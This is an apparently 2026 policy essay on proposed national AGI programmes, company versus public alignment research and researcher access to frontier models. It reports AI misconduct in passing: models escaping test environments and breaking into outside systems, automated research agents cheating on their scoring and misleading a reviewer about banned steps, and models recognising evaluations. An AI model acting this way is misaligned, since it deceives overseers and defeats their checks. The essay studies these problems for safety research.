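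### What $24 billion would buy now

Hammond compared the Manhattan Project, which cost $24 billion in current dollars, with GPT-4, which cost at most $200 million to train. The Manhattan Project's budget would have paid for at least 120 models like GPT-4, and Hammond thought several billion dollars would be enough to get well ahead of the AI companies.

Training has since become much more expensive. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, mention a possible cost of $100 billion for a single model by 2027. That is a projection, and the real figure may be far lower, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number:

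| Cost of one training run | Runs that $24 billion would pay for |
|---|---|
| $200 million (highest estimate for GPT-4) | 120 |
| $1 billion | 24 |
| $10 billion | 2 |
| $100 billion (projection for 2027) | None |

At $10 billion a run, the government could perhaps match the companies for a while, but the premise that it could cheaply train models years ahead of them no longer holds. It could still outspend them if it gave AI the priority it gave the Second World War. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of US economic output a year, which they put at $100 billion today. Each year's spending would be more than four times Hammond's total.

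Other parts of the plan have aged better. Companies still have little reason to train models that are useful only for research, and outside scientists still need somewhere to study the most capable ones. The case for sealed data centres is stronger than it was in 2023, because models have since escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems. The government could require companies to bring their dangerous models to a secure site for testing, which would cost much less than training its own and would keep most of the plan's value.

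### Programmes to build AGI first

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of the ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in every kind of thinking and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

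The Commission asked Congress for two measures. The first would let the government sign broad contracts lasting several years with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The second would have the secretary of defense give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the American system for defence orders, so suppliers would have to fill orders for it before others. All 12 commissioners approved the report. The recommendation contains no budget and does not mention safety or alignment.

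A freelance journalist's response, *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race* (2024), called the evidence behind the recommendation threadbare. If correct, this is a serious criticism, because a country that races against a rival who is far behind, or not racing at all, takes extra risks for nothing.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecasts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a prediction. He expects officials to ignore the problem until a frightening demonstration, then act quickly, as Congress did when it approved trillions of dollars within weeks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

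In the project he imagines, the government might work with the AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, through defence contracts and a joint venture, and would not need to nationalise them. The companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. Private firms could sell civilian products later, as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

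Aschenbrenner argues that security alone justifies a government project. He thinks no private company could protect its model weights from the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and that a careful developer's precautions become useless once somebody careless has stolen its model. On alignment, he argues that the leading project may have to give up part of its lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months when the measurements look ambiguous, and that competing companies would find this very hard. He isn't confident a government would handle such decisions well, but he thinks it would do better than start-ups.

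The period his forecast covers has not ended, so it's too early to call it wrong. Some of the conditions he described have appeared, including serious incidents caused by AI models and alarm in Washington, but the merger has not happened.

### What a careful national project would require

A government that took over AGI development would need rules for deciding when to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a set of these rules, based on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. It takes no position on whether centralisation is a good idea. It notes that the government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept contracts, and to take so much of the available compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, though the legality of this is contested.

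A civilian board of technical experts would hold most of the veto power, with legal authority from Congress to approve or block the training and internal use of large models. This would be a big change from the 1940s, when a panel of four physicists advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee but had no seat on it and no binding authority. The board would decide only whether a model was technically safe, leaving elected officials and their advisers to decide what to do with it.

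The technical teams would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, at four points:

- before training begins;
- after the first and largest stage of training;
- before anyone inside the project uses the model for research or other work;
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or compute.

A large majority of the board would have to agree each time. Nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that a large core meltdown is expected less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an advanced AI model.

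Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run immediately, as a worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it tried to persuade them. Whoever ordered the pause might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and only more senior people could extend it. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that this creates an opportunity for sabotage, but a saboteur could not keep the project stopped for long without convincing somebody else.

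To pass bad news upwards quickly, teams would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in compute, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Her precedent for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a channel that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take the dispute to an independent panel, and could stay anonymous by having someone else represent them.

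Several separate teams would check the project's work:

- An audit team would look for weaknesses in its alignment methods.
- A risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, without having any part in managing that risk.
- A third group would follow Chinese progress and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, a foreign military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
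- Another team, probably in a national laboratory, would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.

The project would also limit how far AI systems could speed up its research, because human supervisors would have to keep pace. If AI made development 30 times faster, supervision might need at least 30 times as many hours.

Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team for each promising approach to alignment, which would apply the Alignment Project's strategy of backing many approaches, but within one institution. She also wants the crash programme to keep measuring how hard alignment is, and to be ready to give up on building AGI quickly if alignment looks too hard.

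These rules would probably stop the race. Hastings-Woodhouse says that researchers cannot yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that obeyed the rules would have to wait for scientific breakthroughs, a delay she accepts. The Commission asked for the opposite, and a programme that Congress had funded to beat China probably could not obey the rules for long unless the law gave the board its powers from the beginning.

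### A smaller national centre

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written by a fellow in the Federation of American Scientists' policy programme, proposes a much smaller effort. It would enlarge the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose budget in mid-2025 was only $10 million a year. The new centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even at the highest figures, setting it up and running it for five years would cost about $1 billion, roughly 4% of Hammond's $24 billion.

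The centre would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, warn the president in an emergency, and do or fund research on alignment, control and security. It would have 80 to 150 technical staff. Between 40% and 60% of all its employees would work on technical research, including evaluations, interpretability and alignment. It would not train frontier models, so 128 to 512 advanced chips might be enough, compared with 200,000 in an xAI data centre. The chips would have to be in an air-gapped building that could resist attacks by the most capable states. Without one, the centre could not safely hold a company's model weights, which would severely limit its work.

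This plan keeps the parts of Hammond's proposal that still make sense at 2026 prices. It does not add another competitor, and it leaves the companies free to race. It calls for a White House study of whether the centre needs new legal powers, such as a right of access to models, but does not propose compelling anyone to cooperate. The centre would be an alignment and testing institute with unusually good security, and politicians could probably agree to it more easily than to a crash programme.

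### Apollo as the other model

Chessen, a RAND policy fellow and former American diplomat, and Martell, the Pentagon's former chief AI officer, would keep the programme as large but model it on Apollo, which was public and civilian and cost about as much relative to the economy as the Manhattan Project. Besides safety and security research, their programme would pay for new technical approaches, education, data, power stations and practical uses of AI in fields such as healthcare.

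They think openness would help the public trust AI, and they cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it has caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost public support because people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. They also expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a "wonder weapon", so they expect the country that uses it best to gain more than the country that invents it.

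The Apollo model answers the objection to secrecy fairly well. It is a weaker model for alignment because alignment would be one of many goals, and the programme could look successful by delivering power stations and school courses without solving it. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, and its engineers had a goal that the public could see achieved on television.

### The physicists of 1942 and the alignment problem

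The Manhattan Project's scientists also knew what success would look like. Physicists understood nuclear fission well enough by March 1941 for the British government to conclude that someone would build a bomb. In December 1942 a team in Chicago produced the first controlled chain reaction. Much of the remaining work was extremely difficult engineering that money could speed up, above all producing enough uranium and plutonium. The final test was also simple. In July 1945 the scientists successfully detonated a bomb in the desert.

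Alignment researchers have no theory comparable to the Manhattan Project's. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible. Researchers also lack a comparable test, because a model that behaves well in an evaluation may be aligned or may have recognised that it was being tested. If the first real test involves a system more capable than its overseers, they may not get a second attempt. Even $24 billion could not buy a solution, because nobody knows what to build.

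Extra money could still buy many experiments at once, including some with Hammond's deliberately misbehaving models, and these might eventually produce a theory. Some related problems suit a crash programme well. One is building secure data centres, because engineers know roughly what these require and can hire expert attackers to test the security. Hardware that verifies how AI chips are used is another good candidate.

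The Manhattan Project analogy fits the race to AGI better than it fits alignment. Developers already know that more compute tends to produce more capable models, and capability research has clearer measures of success, as METR described. Managers of a project with both aims and a deadline would therefore find it much easier to show results by spending money on capability. Any combined programme would need to reserve a fixed share of its budget for alignment, like the 25% minimum for foundational research in the Centre for Future Generations' plan for a European laboratory.

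A crash programme can move fast once a government believes in it, but the Manhattan Project took more than two years to reach that point. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939. The physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money, according to Situational Awareness. An American committee ignored British findings for months, and the full effort started only in December 1941.

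### Secrecy, rivals and concentrated power

A project that built AGI would be a major target for spies. Tschirhart and Stockton (2025) report in *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that it would need the highest of five security levels defined by RAND researchers. The attackers could include state organisations with more than 1,000 people, who might recruit the project's staff, tamper with equipment, or infer a model's design from a building's electricity use. The project would need guarded and isolated buildings, components from trusted suppliers and constant monitoring of employees.

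Staff would also need security clearances, which can take months or years. By some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, so investigators might be unable to clear many of the people the project most needed. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND research, says the strictest rules would affect only small groups, because most employees would not need to read the full weights. That makes the idea more practical, but it assumes that other secrets, such as training methods, matter less than the weights.

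Secrecy is a particular problem for alignment research because an unpublished method is no longer a public good. It protects people only from the secret project's own models, and outside scientists can't check it for mistakes. A crash programme could publish its alignment research and keep its model weights secret, but officials would have to argue over whether to publish each paper that might also help make models more capable.

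Chessen and Martell fear that a militarised American project would drive China into a race that the United States might lose, because China can build power stations and data centres quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for the possibility that a nuclear-armed state will threaten to attack before AGI is finished. She also notes that several Manhattan Project scientists, who had accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere, later blamed their haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. She proposes keeping the people who assess foreign progress separate from those who build AGI, since the builders would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

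Supporters reply that the race already exists, and that a merger would make it easier to pause, as Brundage argued for his international project. A government that controls all frontier development could set a single threshold for pausing, and could pause without losing ground to a domestic competitor. Aschenbrenner suggests it could also share the peaceful benefits of AI with states that give up their own superintelligence projects, much as the nuclear powers offered civilian technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons.

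This is the best argument for a national project, but its strength depends on who runs the project and how close the rivals are. An administration that believed China was three months behind might pause less readily than a worried company would. The argument also shows only that a state must be able to restrain the companies, which it could do by law. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that the government define the point at which automated AI research becomes severely dangerous. It would then give companies that passed this point incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety or wider use of existing models. This approach needs no secret laboratory, though they are not sure that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

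The dispute over power is harder to settle. Chessen and Martell say that democracy depends on spreading power, and that a secret central project would concentrate it. Aschenbrenner answers that without a project, a few unelected chief executives would have the same power with far fewer checks. Courts, elections and military law have long kept the armed forces under civilian control, and he trusts them more than a company's board. But those checks work only if the people who operate them know what is going on, and he acknowledges that Congress and even the vice-president did not during the Manhattan Project. To avoid repeating that, he proposes that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. A critic could accept all of this and still worry that a government with AGI would need its soldiers and officials much less than past governments did.

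### What the US government has done

The Genesis Mission is the programme that officials most often compare to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a project to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform". After a year, around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in compute, model access and other support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

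Genesis has the budget of a large programme but lacks a crash programme's focus on a single goal. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* counts 297 projects, in fields from health to space, and reports that the programme's leaders declined to name a single result that would define success. They want to double the productivity of American research within ten years. Congress has also been less generous than one would expect in an emergency. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft in November 2026 offered about $468 million for work related to Genesis.

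The US government has become more involved with frontier models. In May 2026 thezvi wrote in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the Commerce Department was deciding who could use the most powerful model, while intelligence and security officials disputed who should be in charge. The following month CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* reported an executive order under which companies could choose to give the government up to 30 days to review a model before release, whereas Hammond's proposal would have been compulsory for companies.

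In early October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force is a committee, not the crash programme its name suggests. It has 120 days to write a report on AI risks and policy, and its charter raises the possibility of legally requiring companies to report hacking and security breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that it had no lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

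At its first meeting, the Force asked the president's science advisers to examine three subjects, including "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). This is the closest the Force has come to alignment, but it is a study of the risk rather than research funding. In November, the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign interference and misuse, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*.

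As of late November 2026, the government has not publicly merged the frontier developers, compelled them to do alignment research together, or opened an air-gapped data centre for dangerous models. Congress has also not publicly funded the AGI programme its Commission recommended two years earlier. The federal effort closest to Hammond's fourth function is AI Forge, which has promised university researchers access to frontier models and compute.

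## The case for doing alignment research inside the companies

A crash programme would have to gather researchers, compute and frontier models in one place. Frontier developers have already done this, largely at their own expense, so some argue that governments should leave most alignment research to them.

Outside researchers lack access to frontier developers' training processes. Baines and colleagues, for example, could not be sure that the results of their alignment midtraining study applied to frontier models. A researcher at a frontier developer could have tried the same test on the company's own training process.

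### The advantages of working inside

A developer can study a new model before release, while most outsiders have to wait. This matters because alignment researchers are preparing for AI systems that do not exist yet, and the newest models are the closest substitute. Geoffrey Irving accepts that last point in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, but doubts that the companies' approach will be enough. He has a stake in the argument because he has left AISI and co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that does the kind of research he thinks companies neglect.

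Company researchers can also see how a model came to behave as it does. Around 2022 Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. The team then trained it to write poetry, and it wrote racist poems. The researchers knew what they had added to the training and could change it. Someone who saw only the finished chatbot would have had to guess why its poems were racist when its factual answers were not.

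A company that finds a better alignment method can put it into its next model, while an academic can only publish it and hope that a developer tries it. OpenAI argues that responsible development needs a lot of alignment work tightly integrated with building and releasing models, and that gradual releases reveal problems early.

Even if governments paid for all the basic research, companies would still need their own alignment teams to adapt published methods to training processes that are mostly secret, and to check that those methods do not make the model worse in other ways. Governments therefore have to decide what to fund in addition to company research.

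### What the alignment teams work on

Irving describes the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as versions of the same three-part strategy:

- **Character training** gives a model good general dispositions, in the hope that it will keep them as it becomes more capable.
- **Scalable oversight** uses AI models to help supervise other models or themselves, so that supervision can keep up when people no longer understand all the work.
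- **Monitoring** looks for bad behaviour in what a model writes and in its internal workings, so that the developer can correct it.

According to Irving, Anthropic explains to its models what good character is and adds only a few hard rules, while OpenAI uses many more rules and puts more weight on deference to people. He knows less about Google DeepMind's approach.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* covers a range of the company's recent work. In one study, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A second project developed a method that searches for whole categories of user requests that make a model act out of character, so that developers can find such failures before release. A third built AI agents that do alignment research themselves. The agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it, which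 resembles the problem people will have with AI systems more capable than themselves. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026) reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, well ahead of human researchers, but also found ways to cheat on the scoring.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, on whether AI agents could find training methods that correct known faults in other models. They chose ten faults: deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), hallucination, concealed uncertainty, reward hacking, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, compliance with "jailbreaks" that disguise a harmful request, and obedience to instructions hidden in a document the model is processing.

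For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating this cycle:

1. An agent reads the survey and the results so far, chooses a method, and describes it in a short paper before it has any results.
2. A monitoring model reads the code. It rejects the method if it uses test data or copies the behaviour of a more capable model.
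3. The agent trains a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result where the other four can see it.

The score measures how much of the available improvement a method achieves. On a test where a perfect model scores 1,

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap to 1.0. For each fault, Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement. They also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

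The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, their best method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods generally remained effective in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

#### The comparison with people

For seven of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had published on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen's team then implemented and tested.

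The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the methods of six researchers closed an average of 20%. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues write that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, while the agents could learn from one attempt and try again. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be inflated by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. That much luck could not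 explain the 65-point difference on deception, but the chance to revise might explain much of it. A fairer test would give the researchers the same number of attempts, or at least the same number of hours with the results in front of them.

The study is good evidence that AI agents can quickly search through methods for fixing faults that people already know how to measure. It provides much less evidence about problems that nobody can measure yet, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to those. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

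#### Cheating, and a test on a frontier model

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent used training data that imitated the format of the tests, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned step. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the methods reported as winners came from cheating. But the agents did not try very hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues expect that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation itself. One remedy they suggest is training the agents to describe their actions more faithfully in their written reasoning.

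In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet could only create training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of about 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. Sonnet's score is less impressive because it had spent those 60 hours working towards that audit. The experiment is still important to the case for research inside the companies, because only Anthropic had the early model needed to run it.

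Most of the study, however, did not need inside access. The main experiments used small models that anyone can download and an agent that customers can rent by the hour. At half an hour each, the 1,601 training runs would take about 800 hours on one chip, not counting the tests, which a well-funded university group could manage. Automation could strengthen the companies' position if they keep their best research agents to themselves for months, but it could also let a small outside team do far more.

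### A narrow range of methods

Critics of leaving alignment research to companies argue that the companies concentrate on experiments with current models and neglect theory. Irving says the three companies do hardly any theoretical work. He attributes this to decades of machine learning, which have taught researchers that trying things out works. OpenAI and Anthropic staff may therefore have good reason to trust experiments, since the same approach made their companies successful. Irving accepts that they may be right.

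He worries that the evidence could stop being useful when models become more capable than their supervisors. He compares this to Go, where a program trained only against a weak opponent learns tricks that beat that opponent and then loses badly to a strong one. A model trained to satisfy human judges might similarly learn what persuades them rather than what is correct, and the difference would show only once it could outwit them.

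An older experiment at OpenAI found a problem of this kind. Beth Barnes, whom Irving had hired, asked pairs of people to debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the subject. Scalable oversight relies on the hope that the honest side will usually win such a debate. But a dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. The honest debater could say only that there was probably an error somewhere, which sounded unconvincing. Irving says nobody has a good solution. He also says that today's AI models lose accuracy after a few turns of debate, so experiments on them may not reveal the problem, whereas a mathematical model of the debate can.

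Errors in alignment may also be harder to correct than errors in capability. Suppose a developer gets something badly wrong in one of every five new models. When the mistake makes a model less capable, users notice and the company fixes it, but the company may not get another chance if the mistake leaves a superhuman system with dangerous aims. Trial and error, which the companies are very good at, would then work much better for capability than for alignment.

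Chen and colleagues' agents tried a narrow range of methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used some form of preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The agents mostly followed the dominant published methods, so a field that relies on such agents might keep improving the methods it already has and find few new ones. When the researchers required more originality in two further runs, the winning method did much better on power seeking in simulated conversations but worse on sycophancy.

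When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, Glaese said in the UK government's announcement that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches", and described the grant as a complement to OpenAI's internal work. This supports dividing alignment research between companies and independent teams rather than leaving it all to companies.

### Bad news and outside checks

A company that finds a serious alignment problem in its own model has reasons to keep quiet, because publishing the finding could alarm customers, help competitors or invite regulation. It also usually decides which experiments to run and when to stop looking.

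Anthropic has nevertheless published some unflattering results, including reports that teams of agents can be less aligned than single agents and that its automated researchers cheated. These papers count against the idea that companies publish only good news, but they don't show how much bad news remains unpublished. Research on AI agents in general is also easier to release than evidence against a product about to go on sale.

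Chen and colleagues released their code and tests, so other teams can repeat the work on small models. They cannot repeat the Opus 4.8 experiment, because it used an early version of the model that Anthropic has not released. Readers therefore have to take on trust the result that bears most directly on frontier models.

The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures. The version on Anthropic's blog, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, drops that limit and adds "reliably". Both versions include the warning about the human comparison, but someone who sees only the blog's title will probably come away with too strong an impression.

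### What public grants add

Public funding is most useful for work that companies would not do themselves. The table, based mainly on Irving's account and Anthropic's papers, compares some of the Alignment Project's subjects with company research. The last column is a judgement.

| Subject | Company research | Likely additionality of a public grant |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods for known, measurable faults | Extensive, and increasingly automated | Low for new methods, higher for independent tests of company methods |
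| Control and monitoring | Part of all three companies' plans | Moderate, mostly for testing whether the safeguards work |
| Overseeing systems more capable than people | Many experiments, little theory | High for theory |
| Complexity theory and mathematical models of training | Hardly any | High |
| Economic theory of incentives and information | Not part of the main strategy | Probably high |

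AISI deliberately chose subjects it thought the field underrated, and its grants to economists and physicists fit the lower half of the table. Baines and colleagues' work belongs in the first row, but it tested an existing method and found a serious weakness rather than inventing a new method.

Companies can also neglect a subject because it is not promising. Mathematical results about idealised AI systems may never apply to real ones, so the companies' lack of interest could be sensible. A public funder, unlike a company, has a reason to take that risk, because a proof that some form of oversight cannot work would be useful to every developer but would not earn any of them a profit.

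Automation will probably change which alignment research is worth funding. If agents can improve a model's score on a known fault for a few dollars an hour, a grant of several hundred thousand pounds for the same purpose is poor value. Theory may become cheaper too. Irving expects AI to speed it up considerably because computers can check proofs, leaving people to find the right definitions and questions.

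Irving argues that companies already employ so many safety researchers that one more adds less there than in a government or a non-profit. But he thinks it would be bad if they all left at once.

### Outside findings that companies have used

Outside research is worth much less if developers ignore it. Their use of it is difficult to trace, because companies keep most of their training methods secret and do not list the papers behind the models they release.

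Anthropic's study contains one fairly clear example of a publicly employed researcher's finding helping to shape a company's experiment within months. In 2025, researchers including Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind reported that "consistency training", which teaches a model to respond in the same way to different versions of a request, reduced sycophancy and jailbreaks. David Africa, a researcher at AISI, and Arathi Mani later found that it could also entrench a model's existing bad tendencies. Chen and colleagues cite this finding to show that curing one fault can worsen another. In the Opus 4.8 experiment they therefore had Sonnet work on all ten faults together, and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse.

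The agents also drew on academic work. Most of their methods against power seeking used direct preference optimisation, a general training method that Stanford researchers published in 2023. Because the method isn't specific to alignment, its popularity is weak evidence that companies adopt work that is. In another test, the agents closed 29% of the gap on sycophancy with a survey of published research and 21% without it. That was a single run, and the survey covered company papers as well as academic ones, but the result suggests that automated research still benefits from what other people publish.

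These are cases of influence on research, which is easier to achieve than a change in a product. Irving makes the broader claim that AISI has already strengthened the companies' protections by being an independent source of research, but he gives no example of an alignment method that went from AISI into a released model. Funders could make adoption easier to measure by asking developers to report which outside methods they have tried, including those that failed.

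### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project would pay for about 12 projects at the average grant size. It also creates a possible conflict of interest, because some grantees may test methods that OpenAI uses, and AISI, which runs the fund, also tests frontier models.

OpenAI says it did not influence the selection, and the timing supports this, since applicants had submitted their full proposals four months before OpenAI announced its contribution. Renaissance Philanthropy also helps administer the grant.

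That answer does not cover Anthropic, which was a backer from the start. UK AISI let funders score proposals and made no exception for companies, so Anthropic could have scored a proposal to look for flaws in one of its own methods. The guidance does not show that it did, and the conflict-of-interest checks and separate selection board gave some protection.

The rules on publication are a bigger concern. UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and on who was paying for it, and advised them to check the requirements with the funder before releasing results. This may be reasonable for a start-up with private investors or for research that could help an attacker. But a university team with an embarrassing finding about a frontier developer should not have to ask that developer for permission to publish. The fund can also pass on its licence to use grantees'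 inventions. This could speed up adoption, but it is unclear from the guidance whether company backers would get special terms.

Defenders of company money can fairly argue that without it there might be fewer projects. The sums are also tiny for the companies. DIGIT, a technology news site, called the whole £27 million a "rounding error" beside what the industry spends on AI, and questioned how seriously the backers took it. A company has little to gain from steering such a small fund, though it does get good publicity for little money.

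Some simple rules would deal with most of the problem. Companies could give money without the right to score proposals, AISI could publish who paid for each project, and every academic grantee could have the right to publish, subject only to a security review by someone other than the funder. Dependence on the companies' money would be harder to remove. A public fund that has to ask frontier developers for money before each round has a reason to avoid projects that might annoy them, even if no company asks it to.

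## How publicly funded researchers could get access to frontier models

Researchers with public grants depend on frontier developers for models and for some of their funding, though much alignment research doesn't need a frontier model. Model access means what a researcher may do with a model, from sending it prompts to inspecting its weights and training record. A developer can allow one kind of access and refuse another.

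### What each level of access allows

Companies keep most frontier models closed, partly for commercial reasons and partly to prevent misuse. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) point out that this makes it hard for outsiders to do important safety research. They distinguish between sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internal workings, fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) and modifying it in other ways.

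A more recent scheme comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on consultations with 39 experts and describes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an outsider send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information and the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and training data. The project, which Google supported, is about model evaluators rather than alignment researchers, but the levels are useful for both.

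The table splits white-box access in two, because weights and training records help with different questions.

| Access | Alignment research that needs it | Alignment research that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Counting how often a released model cheats on a task | Mathematical theory, such as proofs about debates between AI systems |
| Fine-tuning | Testing whether a little extra training undoes a model's good behaviour | Measuring how often a released model gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
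| Activations and weights | Interpretability | Designing a monitor that watches an agent's actions |
| Training checkpoints and data | Finding out when and why a model picked up a bad habit | Interpretability of the finished model |

Small differences in access can matter a lot. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one. Someone who sees only the chosen token can't tell whether the model was 51% or 97% likely to answer "yes". To estimate a probability near 50% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, they would have to ask about 9,600 times:

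*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² ≈ 9,600.

A researcher who can see the probabilities needs only one prompt. Hurel and colleagues classify these probabilities as grey-box information, along with the model's raw written reasoning. Anyone who studies how to catch a model cheating needs the raw reasoning, because a summary may leave out the sentence that reveals the cheating.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes text. A researcher who wanted to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested could record its activations during obvious tests and during ordinary use, then train a simple program to tell the two apart. If the program also worked on new cases, the researcher could alter those activations and see whether the model's behaviour changed. None of this is possible with prompts alone. Stephen Casper and his co-authors, whose work Hurel and colleagues discuss,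 argue that tests using only prompts cover few of the possible inputs and can lead researchers to mistake the cause of a behaviour.

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved during training, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's experiment. Access matters most for experiments on problems that appear only in the most capable models. The economists and complexity theorists with Alignment Project grants can do most of their work without any model.

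### Credits from companies

The Alignment Project offered its grantees cloud credits for renting computers, on which a team can run or fine-tune an open-weight model. Developers also give researchers credits to prompt, and sometimes fine-tune, models through the developers' own paid APIs.

Credits can make a difference to research on AI agents because an agent may work for hours on each task. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network, the median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, repeating a similar task 200 times to look for a rare behaviour would cost $33,600.

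However, a credit normally buys only the access other customers get, without the weights, activations or checkpoints, and the model usually comes with its safeguards on. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) covers several problems besides cost, including unstable model versions and how companies enforce their rules. If a company retires a model halfway through a two-year project, nobody can repeat the earlier experiments. A researcher who tries to provoke dangerous behaviour can also look like a customer who wants to misuse the model, so the company may suspend the account. Some researchers therefore want a legal safe harbour, a promise that companies will not ban or sue people who run such tests in good faith.

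Along with credits, a public fund could ask its company backers to keep old model versions available, show the raw reasoning to approved researchers and promise not to close their accounts. These requests would be fairly easy for a developer to meet. They would not help researchers who need the weights, but they would make prompt-based research much more reliable.

### Agreements between AISI and the developers

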